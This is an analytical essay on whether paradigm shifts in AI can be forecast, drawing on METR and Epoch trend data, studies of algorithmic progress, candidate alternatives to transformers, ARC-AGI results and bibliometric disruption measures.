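The break is hard to date. Epoch's fit to METR's data puts it in October 2024, just after o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, puts it in February or March of that year. When the writer repeatedly left out a fifth of the points, 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May. Although those dates are before o1-preview, the writer still concluded that built-in reasoning was a likely cause, after drawing separate lines for models with and without it. Another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap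 substantially, although the second model was plainly better. Those models came out in March 2023 and June 2024, on either side of most estimates of the break.

### What else can bend the line?

Laboratories can improve their results without a new method by spending more. Computing budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, and if that growth sped up, capabilities would probably improve faster too. A laboratory can also move money between stages of training. As an illustration, if reinforcement learning rose from 1% to 50% of the budget in two years while the whole budget grew fourfold a year, computation for reinforcement learning would grow 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. Once its share stopped rising, its growth would fall back to fourfold a year.

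*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, also on LessWrong, predicts a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027. If that happens, the faster pace since 2024 will have come partly from catching up, and a forecaster who treated it as a lasting change of slope will have judged too soon.

The trend line can also bend because developers release models more often. Test scores contain some luck, and a record-based trend keeps only the highest scores, so testing more models produces more records that are due to luck. Epoch checked for an effect of release frequency by preparing its data in four ways, and its conclusions held up. Another possible cause, training aimed at the tested skills, is harder to rule out. Epoch's index and METR's horizons both depend on programming skill, which laboratories have worked hard to improve, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they measured separate skills.

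Even if the acceleration is real, built-in reasoning was not the only change that could explain it. Epoch points out that developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use, all within a few months. Some readers of the LessWrong post suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no long reasoning traces, was already good at programming because of reinforcement learning. That would explain why the break seems to come early, and it would make the training method the cause and visible reasoning one of its products. The evidence supports a connection between the acceleration and this group of changes, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

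Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that the move to reasoning models produced about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. At fourfold growth a year, such an increase would take a little over a year and a half. This is a substantial jump, but reasoning models also cost more to run, and the estimate doesn't measure whether the rate of progress changed.

A more recent case shows that a break doesn't require a new paradigm. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would qualify as a shift if the pace lasts. But METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI systems helping with research, and it happened without replacing the transformer or pretraining. Commentary by thezvi adds that the public models alone could be read as a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The change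 of slope becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders who see only public releases may therefore mistake a lasting change of slope for a single step up.

### A large shift inside a smooth trend

A paradigm shift might also transform AI without leaving a visible break in the trend, depending on whether better algorithms come from many small improvements or a few large ones.

Genewein and colleagues think most of the gains in efficiency have come from many small changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes to algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. They took a small transformer, removed or replaced one modern component at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy.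 Most components saved less than half the computation. Together, the tested improvements reduced computation 7.9-fold compared with an older design called an LSTM. This was less than the 21.7-fold reduction found by multiplying the separate savings, because some improvements partly do the same job.

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained models of different sizes. LSTMs, the leading language networks before the transformer, read text in order and carry a memory forward. The transformer's advantage over them grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the computation an LSTM used to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

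This happens when error falls along two power laws with different exponents. Suppose the avoidable error of an LSTM is A·C^(−a) and that of a transformer is B·C^(−b), where C is computation and b is larger than a. If we set the two errors equal, the transformer's saving is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b were 0.65 (an illustrative value), every thousandfold increase in computation would multiply the saving by about 11.

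Extending their measurements to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues got these gains:

| Change | Saving in computation | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the savings multiply. Together the savings come to about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better training data may account for some of it.

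The largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on the measured exponents holding for far bigger models. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But the researchers did not test data selection, and they left out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. Their results are good evidence that one architectural change mattered more than the many small ones between 2012 and 2023. They are weaker evidence against Genewein and colleagues' view of progress since the transformer, because most of the measured gain comes from comparing modern models with LSTMs.

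The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers whose design stays the same while their computation grows. These become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but do not improve at all relative to a plain transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline would see steady algorithmic progress, even though the transformer was the only invention and the later gains came from spending more on computation.

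The transformer, the clearest recent example in AI of one architecture replacing another, could have appeared in the data as years of smooth growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related criticism of the usual model, in which capability equals the quality of algorithms multiplied by training computation. That model implies that a sudden improvement in algorithms raises capability at once. But if the improvement works only at large scale, capability will rise as laboratories acquire the computation to use it, and the chart will show a gradual rise instead of a jump.

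### How often does progress jump?

Evidence from other kinds of software also suggests that visible jumps are unusual. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) summarises a 2013 study by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Over several decades, better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did, and most improvements were fairly smooth on the scale of years.

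This is a rough base rate. Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the fields that are improving quickly. Five fields are also a small sample for estimating how often rare jumps occur, and a curve that is smooth over years can hide a change of method, as the transformer's case shows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a very abrupt shift, accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could earn a fortune. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. None needed a new scientific discovery when it arrived, and each could have come years earlier, but three handpicked successes can't establish how often such breakthroughs happen.

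### From invention to effect

Even a shift that eventually produces a clear break in the trend may take years to do so. About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. If the next shift took as long to produce a break, it would show up in a chart of capability too late to serve as a warning.

Scott Alexander expects a shorter delay next time because the data centres already exist. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it stopped, at the same rate. On this view, the shift would prevent a slowdown instead of causing an acceleration. The trend would show only a pause of a few months, and a forecaster who extended today's line would be right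 without having foreseen the shift.

Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that a few months is too short. Laboratories need both computation and knowledge of how to use it. In 2020, the standard advice for transformers was to use most of any additional computation for larger models. Researchers did not show until 2022, five years after the transformer appeared, that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. A replacement for the transformer would need its own rules, and Gundlach and colleagues think finding them could take similar effort. They also warn that small tests can miss an algorithm whose benefits appear only at full scale.

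AI researchers today have more money, better tools and some knowledge of how to study scaling, so they should learn faster than they did between 2017 and 2022. Alexander's claim that progress would continue at the present rate is harder to defend, because that rate reflects how much transformers improve with extra computation. A different architecture could improve more or less.

### Could a new approach reach AGI in seven years?

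Byrnes thinks an approach that is obscure today could produce AGI within about seven years. Critics consider it extremely unlikely that an unproven method could overtake LLMs so quickly. Seven years after the transformer appeared, models based on it had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. These models still weren't AGI, so the transformer is a precedent only for an obscure approach becoming dominant in that time.

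The rest of Byrnes's case is an argument about how intelligence works. He believes that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method, and that a system based on it would do little of note until researchers had nearly finished building it. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He adds that researchers who got stuck on a detail could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

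Ryan Greenblatt expects a more gradual transition, and his argument does not depend on LLMs reaching AGI. He argues that someone will have a weaker version of a powerful new method before anyone has a complete one. Developers could combine the weaker version with LLMs or train it partly on human examples, which would make it useful earlier and blend its effects into the existing trend. He also expects the first strong version to need an enormous data centre. He thinks AI running on a much larger machine would have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

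They disagree most about whether an incomplete method would be useful. One reader supported Greenblatt by pointing out that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have helped when it first appeared. Another replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in small steps, but if somebody copies a modern engine piece by piece, nothing may work until the last piece is in place. The reply shows that a sudden success is possible, but not that it is likely.

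The game of Go offers a rough guide to how fast a new kind of AI might improve, because DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, much as Byrnes imagines such an AI learning. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human play to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation, if developers adjusted the program well at each level. For AI in general, he expects slower gains of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase, so the same improvement, 5.5 standard deviations, would take about 4.6 tenfold increases. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues project, the improvement would take 1.5 to 2.5 years at the Go rate and 4.6 years at Greenblatt's general rate. A laboratory that already owned a large data centre could make the first part of the improvement much faster by moving machines from LLMs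 to the new method.

Even on Greenblatt's more gradual account, a seven-year path from obscurity to AGI therefore can't easily be dismissed as extremely unlikely. Developing a neglected idea for two or three years and then scaling it up for 4.6 years would take about seven years. This is a fast case, because it assumes that the idea is already good enough to scale and that nothing goes wrong, and most neglected ideas never get that far.

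In that fast case, a chart of record scores would give little warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the best LLM gains 15 points a year, while a new kind of system starts 40 points behind and gains 40 a year. The new system would catch up after 1.6 years. Until then it would set no records, so Epoch's method would leave it out of the fit and the trend would continue unchanged. Plotting the new system separately would show its faster pace much earlier, if somebody was already testing it.

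## Do the weaknesses of today's systems show what comes next?

A new approach may not show up in a chart of record scores until late, so forecasters also look for clues in what today's systems do badly. Genewein and colleagues' research agenda includes the open question of how much forecasters can learn about future paradigm shifts from the "missing pieces and features" of today's architectures. Many critics of LLMs seem to assume they can learn a great deal. These critics point to a fault, such as that LLMs stop learning once developers release them or that they confidently state falsehoods, and conclude that a system without that fault will replace them.

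### From a weakness to a shift

Written out in full, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Today's systems have a certain weakness.
2. The current approach cannot remove it.
3. A known alternative could.
4. Researchers will therefore switch to that alternative.

The conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the weakness exists, and gives the other steps 40%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability of a shift to that alternative by this route is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, and a shift could also happen in other ways.

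The hardest claim to defend is usually that the current approach cannot remove the weakness. Genewein and colleagues list several faults that might require major changes because they may come from training on large, ready-made datasets. LLMs invent facts, perhaps because nothing in the training text marks how uncertain each statement was. They follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document, which may be unavoidable in a good predictor trained on constantly changing kinds of text. They can also draw false conclusions from their own actions when they learn to act from records of what other people did.

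A medical example shows how this self-delusion works. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug only after a positive blood test, 30% of patients test positive, and the records leave out the test. Anyone who reads a prescription in the records can be sure that the patient was ill. But if a model trained on the records writes the prescription, nobody has done a test, and the chance that the patient is ill is still 30%. A model that has only learned to predict records will still treat its own prescription as proof of illness, as it would a doctor's. More records of the same kind won't help, because the test is missing from all of them.

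This argument applies only to prediction, so it doesn't prove that the current approach can't remove the fault. A model that is also trained by reinforcement, on what happens to patients after it writes prescriptions, can learn that its own decisions are not evidence of illness. Developers already train models on the results of the models' own actions. Genewein and colleagues report that extensions of the paradigm have reduced every fault on their list to some degree in newer models, though they don't know whether this will continue. They also think the paradigm may evolve more by adding components than by replacing them. Showing that the paradigm can't do something therefore requires ruling out everything researchers might add to it, not just finding a limit on one component.

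Claims that a known alternative could do better tend to compare the known weaknesses of LLMs with hopes for the alternative, because thousands of researchers have searched for faults in LLMs and far fewer have searched for faults in their rivals. Even a laboratory that accepted the comparison might not switch, since a replacement would have to match the transformer at everything else it does, and the laboratory may have commercial reasons not to pay for the search for a replacement.

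### What the candidates would replace

Continual learning, in its narrow sense, would replace frozen parameters. The main obstacle is that a network stores old skills in the same parameters that a new lesson changes, so learning one thing can erase another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A well-known remedy from 2017 adds a penalty to the training objective:

new loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

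Here θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on the parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes important parameters hard to change while leaving unimportant ones free to learn. As a network accumulates skills, fewer of its parameters can change freely.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an LLM write its own study notes on a passage and then update its parameters by training on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But as the updates accumulated, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier ones. The alternative within the current paradigm is to keep the model's parameters fixed and have it save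 notes to a file, where they remain unless someone deletes them.

State-space models and other linear-time architectures would replace attention. In the simplest kind, each new token x (a word or part of a word) updates the model's fixed-size summary h of the text so far:

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

Because the summary never grows, it can't hold everything. A one-million-bit summary has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and there are far more possible two-million-bit texts, so some of those texts must share a summary. A model that has only the summary can't tell them apart. Attention avoids this by keeping every earlier token available, which is why most designers of linear-time models keep some attention layers.

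In October 2025, two Chinese companies came to opposite conclusions about such hybrids. Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, which has three linear layers for every attention layer. The company reported that it beat a model with full attention after the same training, and generated text up to six times as fast at a length of one million tokens. MiniMax had used linear attention in seven of every eight layers in its January model, but went back to full attention for its M2 model in October. It said the hybrid had scored as well on standard benchmarks, but did worse at complex, multi-step reasoning at a larger scale.

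Yann LeCun proposes replacing text prediction with learning a world model, or internal simulation, mostly from video. Predicting every pixel wastes computation on details like the movement of leaves, so his design predicts summaries instead. One network turns each part of a video into a list of numbers, and another predicts the numbers for a hidden part from those for the visible parts. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. The designers have to prevent the first network from giving every video the same numbers, which would make the distance zero without teaching it anything useful.

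A robot can use such a model to plan. It predicts the summary that each of several sequences of actions would lead to, then chooses the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of a picture of its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop, learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. In 2025, it controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and Meta reported that it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it is still far from the reasoning and conversation that LLMs can already do.

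Gary Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. The network proposes an answer, and a conventional program calculates or checks the parts that need exactness. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two such systems, one of which wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. This seemed to support Marcus, but a year later a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard while writing its proofs in ordinary language.

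Symbolic checking is still used. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch in 2026, many with proofs in Lean. But if a language model writes the proof and Lean only checks it, the paradigm has gained a tool without having any central part replaced. If "neurosymbolic" is defined broadly enough to include this, Marcus would be right even without a paradigm shift.

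Steven Byrnes expects a larger change, to a learning method like the brain's. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million similar units that start out largely random and learn nearly everything. Humans used this one design to invent farming, science and computers, so some learning method must be able to do what LLMs can't. This is a strong argument that an alternative exists, but not that anyone knows what it is. Byrnes says that dozens of theories of how the cortex works contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toys.

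In 2025, a network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved about a third of the puzzles in a well-known reasoning test with only 27 million parameters. It combined a slow process with a fast one, as its designers said the brain does, but most of the benefit came from revising its answer repeatedly. When ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, replaced the special design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer did nearly as well. *Less is More*, which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, dropped the comparison with the brain and got better results from an even smaller network.

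Neuromorphic hardware would replace conventional chips. In an ordinary computer, data constantly move between memory and processor, and Genewein and colleagues warn that this traffic could come to account for most of the time that large models take. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the units that compute. Each unit adds up its incoming signals and sends a spike only when the total passes a threshold, so inactive units use very little energy.

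The brain's energy efficiency shows how much AI systems could improve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* estimates that a person's brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session of puzzles, while running GPT-6 Astra on one version of the test cost about $26,000. But ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses, mostly for their time. Customers choosing between a person and a model compare prices, and the brain's efficiency hardly affects the price of hiring someone.

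In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented SpikingBrain, one of the largest language models built with spiking units. They reported that on an input of four million tokens, it started answering more than 100 times as fast as a standard model. However, it ran on conventional graphics processors and was initialized with the parameters of an existing transformer. It also used a form of attention that needs less computation, which probably explains most of the speedup. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers too. If these candidates keep succeeding in this way, they may change the paradigm without replacing the transformer, its best-known component.

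### The search for cheaper attention

Attention's obvious weakness is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. In 2020, GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers had already begun to propose versions that needed less computation, and Reformer, Linformer, Performer, BigBird and dozens of others followed. By mid-2023, none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches.

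The weakness was real but mattered less than it seemed. Suppose a standard transformer represents each token with d numbers, and n tokens precede the current one. In each layer, a new token needs about 12d² multiplications regardless of the text's length, plus about 2dn for attention. The ratio of the second amount to the first is n/(6d). For GPT-3, d was 12,288, so even at the end of a full context window, attention added less than 3% to the work.

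Memory was a more pressing problem, because a simple program stores the result of every comparison. In 2022, FlashAttention solved much of this problem by processing the comparisons in small blocks, without storing them all. It gives the same results as ordinary attention, so nobody had to change the architecture. Developers later extended their models to handle inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some cases a million.

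At those lengths, the alternatives save much more computation. With GPT-3's value of d, attention takes as much computation as everything else at about 74,000 tokens and nearly 14 times as much at a million. This may be why hybrids began to look attractive in 2025, after years in which the same argument had failed. A forecaster in 2020 who predicted a shift to linear-time models because of attention's main weakness may yet be right about the direction, but would have been years too early and would probably have expected them to replace attention completely.

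### Puzzles that needed new ideas

The ARC-AGI benchmarks offer a more direct test, because their designers built them around weaknesses of existing AI. The researcher François Chollet published the original in 2019. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every task follows a different logic and requires only basic ideas, such as objects and simple counting, that children typically acquire before age four. Memorised facts should therefore help little.

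After its 2025 contest, ARC Prize still had the line "New ideas still needed" on its website. The winning entry had scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per task. Commercial models, which did not have to run so cheaply, soon did far better. The best score had been 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and in September OpenAI itself reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

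Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark consists of small games that, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to explore to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. The Decoder reported that the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the launch.

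Part of the weakness came from the test setup. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that in this second harness Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result with an earlier model. With retained reasoning and compression, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

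Keeping the model's earlier reasoning was enough for these games, with the parameters still frozen, so the scores in March did not show that LLMs needed a new kind of memory, as a critic might have concluded at the time. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because it treats them all alike, and thinks a future AGI should succeed in it. That is reasonable for a contest, but the harness that keeps earlier reasoning is more informative for judging whether a weakness requires a new architecture.

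ARC Prize's own forecast, that AI would keep needing many more moves than people even in games it could solve, also failed. In the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The players were members of the public not chosen for skill at puzzles, so Astra may not have beaten experts. Still, the predicted gap in how quickly people and AI learn from experience was gone.

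Astra, a language model, built explicit world models out of symbols without anyone replacing its architecture, which bears on the arguments of both LeCun and Marcus. In its notes, it represented each game with a compact set of symbols for the objects, their positions and the effects of each action, and it used these to plan. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. In another setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs to find paths through a maze and track moving guards, and it checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

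Whether this refutes the claim that new ideas were needed depends on when someone made it. ARC Prize (2025) says its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, pinpointed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and considers these models as important as the invention of LLMs. Someone who said in 2020 that larger pretrained models alone would not solve ARC-AGI-1 was right, because the solution needed a new way of training and running them. But reasoning models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 appeared in early 2025. If they were part of the paradigm by then, anyone who said that ARC-AGI-2 needed something beyond that paradigm was probably wrong.

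### Have the benchmarks missed the weakness?

Sceptics can reply that the benchmarks did not measure the weakness they had in mind. Once a benchmark becomes famous, laboratories can train for its format even if they never see its secret tasks. Anthropic has not explained Claude Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, and adds that other independent tests suggested narrower gains. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation.

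ARC Prize agrees that solving its games doesn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end, and most jobs have none of these features. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents never fundamentally changed course when their approach was failing, a problem that such games can fail to reveal.

The reply is fair, but if sceptics use it after every result, a solved benchmark can only ever show that the benchmark was bad. To avoid this, a sceptic has to say in advance what LLMs will fail to do and for how long. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. This is clear, but as one of his readers objected, almost no human could pass, so the test can't identify what people have and LLMs lack.

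A better test would focus on LLMs' frozen parameters. Some sceptics think that LLMs fail when a job depends on a lot of interconnected knowledge that isn't on the internet, such as how one company's software, customers and staff fit together. Researchers could give a frozen model and some newly hired people the same job at such a company for three months, with no limit on the notes the model can keep. If the model improved as much as the people, the need for continual learning would no longer be a good reason to expect a shift. If several generations of models stopped improving after the first week while the people kept getting better, the case for a shift would be much stronger.

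Marcus's concern is reliability, which benchmarks of peak ability measure poorly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a test of 544 elementary questions, with slight variations, that checks whether models get simple things right every time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99.9%. Google says leading models have made significant progress on the test over the past six months. If that progress continues until simple errors have almost disappeared, it will count against the view that reliability needs a different architecture.

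Some claims are much harder to test. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", which resembles Jeannot's worry that language models only recombine what they have learned. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton, whereas Jeannot would stop the training data at 1905. They think this model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Nobody can run the experiment, because people before Newton did not write nearly enough. A smaller model trained on the surviving texts would probably fail too, but the lack of data could be the reason.

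### How far to move a forecast

Some past AI systems were replaced because of their weaknesses, so a fair test has to count those cases too. The table lists some of the best-known cases, but they aren't a random sample, so their proportions don't show how often weaknesses lead to replacement.

| Weakness | Proposed remedy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting rules from experts was slow | Learn the rules from data | Machine learning replaced expert systems |
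| LSTMs lost track of distant words and were slow to train | Attention | The transformer replaced them |
| Attention is expensive for long texts | Linear-time architectures | Attention survived, sometimes in hybrids |
| Models failed at unfamiliar puzzles | Unspecified new ideas | LLMs trained to reason solved most of them |
| Models failed at unfamiliar games | Better exploration and memory | An LLM with retained reasoning solved nearly all of them |
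| Models made errors in olympiad proofs | Formal symbolic checking | LLMs later succeeded in ordinary language |

Expert systems and LSTMs show that the argument from weaknesses sometimes works. But in both cases we know which shift happened and are looking back for the weakness it removed, and almost any successful technology has removed some weakness of its predecessor. A forecaster has to start from a long list of weaknesses and guess which one will matter. The more obvious weakness of LSTMs was their poor memory for distant words. They also had to process the words of a training text one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once, which suits graphics processors. This practical advantage probably mattered at least as much as better memory.

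A list of weaknesses adds little to a forecast by itself. Suppose a forecaster gives a 29% chance to a large shift within three years, as the clusters of landmarks since 2010 suggest. If a shift were coming, the probability that critics could list serious weaknesses might be 98%. If no shift were coming, it might still be 95%. By Bayes' rule, the list then raises the forecast from 29% to 29.6%. The base rate already reflects most of this information, because dominant approaches had serious weaknesses in every year, whether or not something replaced them.

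More specific evidence should change the forecast more. If an alternative matched a leading LLM at full scale, on the same budget and across a wide range of tasks, that result might be four times as likely if a shift were near as if it were not, and the forecast would rise from 29% to 62%. None of the 2025 results described here comes close. Evidence that researchers are fixing the current paradigm's weaknesses from within it should lower the forecast. If the progress on ARC-AGI had a 40% chance of happening with a shift on the way and a 70% chance without one, the forecast would fall from 29% to 19%. These likelihoods are all illustrative, and the last two could be closer together, since LLMs might improve quickly until something better appears.

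The answer to Genewein and colleagues' question therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Missing features are fairly good evidence of what researchers will try to add, because so many people are working on them, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the solution will replace a central part of the paradigm. Someone could reasonably give an 80% chance that leading models will learn on the job by 2030, but only a 15% chance that they will do it with something other than a transformer.

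## Can a shift be spotted early in the research literature?

Deep learning and the transformer appeared in research papers years before most people noticed them. If the next shift is also in print already, a forecaster could look for it there instead of guessing from the faults of today's systems. People who study science statistically can search databases of millions of papers. They can identify past breakthroughs fairly well, but doing so early is much harder.

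### Measuring a breakthrough afterwards

The best-known measure is the disruption index, or CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017. Their idea was that a breakthrough makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite the new work and stop citing the work behind it. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, explain how the index sorts later papers into three groups. F is the number that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. The index is:

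D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

It runs from −1, for a paper that only reinforced earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely displaced it.

Suppose that ten years after publication, 50 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 40 cite only the references. The index is (50 − 10)/100, or 0.4. One year after publication, the counts for the same paper might have been 1, 5 and 14, which gives (1 − 5)/20, or −0.2. Early adopters of a method usually compare it with the old one and cite both, so the index turns positive only once the papers that cite the new work alone outnumber those that cite both.

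Chen, Bornmann and Bu (2025), in *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows*, measured how long the disruption index takes to become reliable, using millions of papers from economics, physics, microbiology and nursing. The index was unstable after three years, but after ten it agreed with a paper's final classification more than 80% of the time. Extreme cases showed up sooner, with 60% to 80% of them identifiable after five years. AI papers may collect citations faster than papers in those four fields, but a five-year wait after the transformer paper would have ended only a few months before ChatGPT's release.

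The index also has technical faults. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which increases R, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that this pushes scores towards zero. That could help explain why Michael Park and colleagues found in 2023 that papers in every discipline had become less disruptive since the Second World War. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends their finding.

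Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, although the total number of papers grew enormously. If AI follows this pattern, forecasters should measure the gap between paradigm shifts in years rather than in research effort. But the paper uses a fixed cut-off for "highly disruptive", which becomes harder to reach as reference lists get longer, so the true number of highly disruptive papers could have risen.

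### Forecasting which ideas will meet

Another approach is to try to predict the breakthrough using a concept network. Each node in the network is an idea, such as "quantum algorithm", and each link joins two ideas that appear in the same papers. A program uses the network's past growth to predict which pairs of ideas later papers will link. Mario Krenn and Anton Zeilinger did this for quantum physics in 2020. In 2022, Krenn and a larger group applied the method to AI research in *Predicting the future of AI with AI*.

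*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) forecasts which concepts in quantum computing will be studied together. It builds a network for each year from 1990 to 2023, using the concepts listed under quantum computing in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. Two concepts are linked if enough papers that year used both, with the minimum rising from two papers in the early years to seven in 2023. One model predicts whether a pair will be linked one to five years later, and another predicts how many papers will use both concepts.

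The models used 59 features of the network. One of the most useful was the Adamic–Adar index, which adds up 1/log(n) over all the neighbours that two concepts share, where n is the number of links each neighbour has. A shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43, and one with 1,000 links adds 0.14. Two concepts that share an obscure neighbour are therefore more likely to become linked than two that share "computer".

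Given a random pair that ended up linked and a random pair that did not, the model ranks the linked pair higher about 95% of the time, a measure called the AUC. The AUC was only slightly lower for predictions five years ahead than for one year ahead. Maillart and colleagues trained the method on earlier years, tested it on 2022 and 2023, and got similar results for robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. Previous models had reached about 90%.

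This is less impressive than it sounds. At five years, the most informative feature was whether the two concepts were already linked, so part of the score comes from predicting that existing links will last. Maillart and colleagues also say that they forecast the "structural precursors" of breakthroughs. They left for later work the question of whether the links they predict lead to disruptive papers more often than other links do.

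### Do new combinations lead to shifts?

Link prediction can find shifts only if shifts begin with new combinations of ideas. Many researchers believe they do, but Li, Lin and Wu think breakthroughs more often come from replacement, which requires an invention to do the same job better than an existing one. They give the example of a microwave oven with a built-in television, which would be a new combination but wouldn't replace people's televisions.

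Researchers scored the novelty of 41 million papers by how unusual the pairs of journals in each reference list were, and compared this with each paper's disruption index. The two were negatively correlated in every broad field, period and team size. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers cited seven standard works of logic and mathematics, so it looks conventional by the novelty measure, but its disruption index is 0.71. Among disruptive papers, the higher the disruption, the closer the paper's topic was to that of its most-cited reference, as one would expect if the paper was an alternative to that reference.

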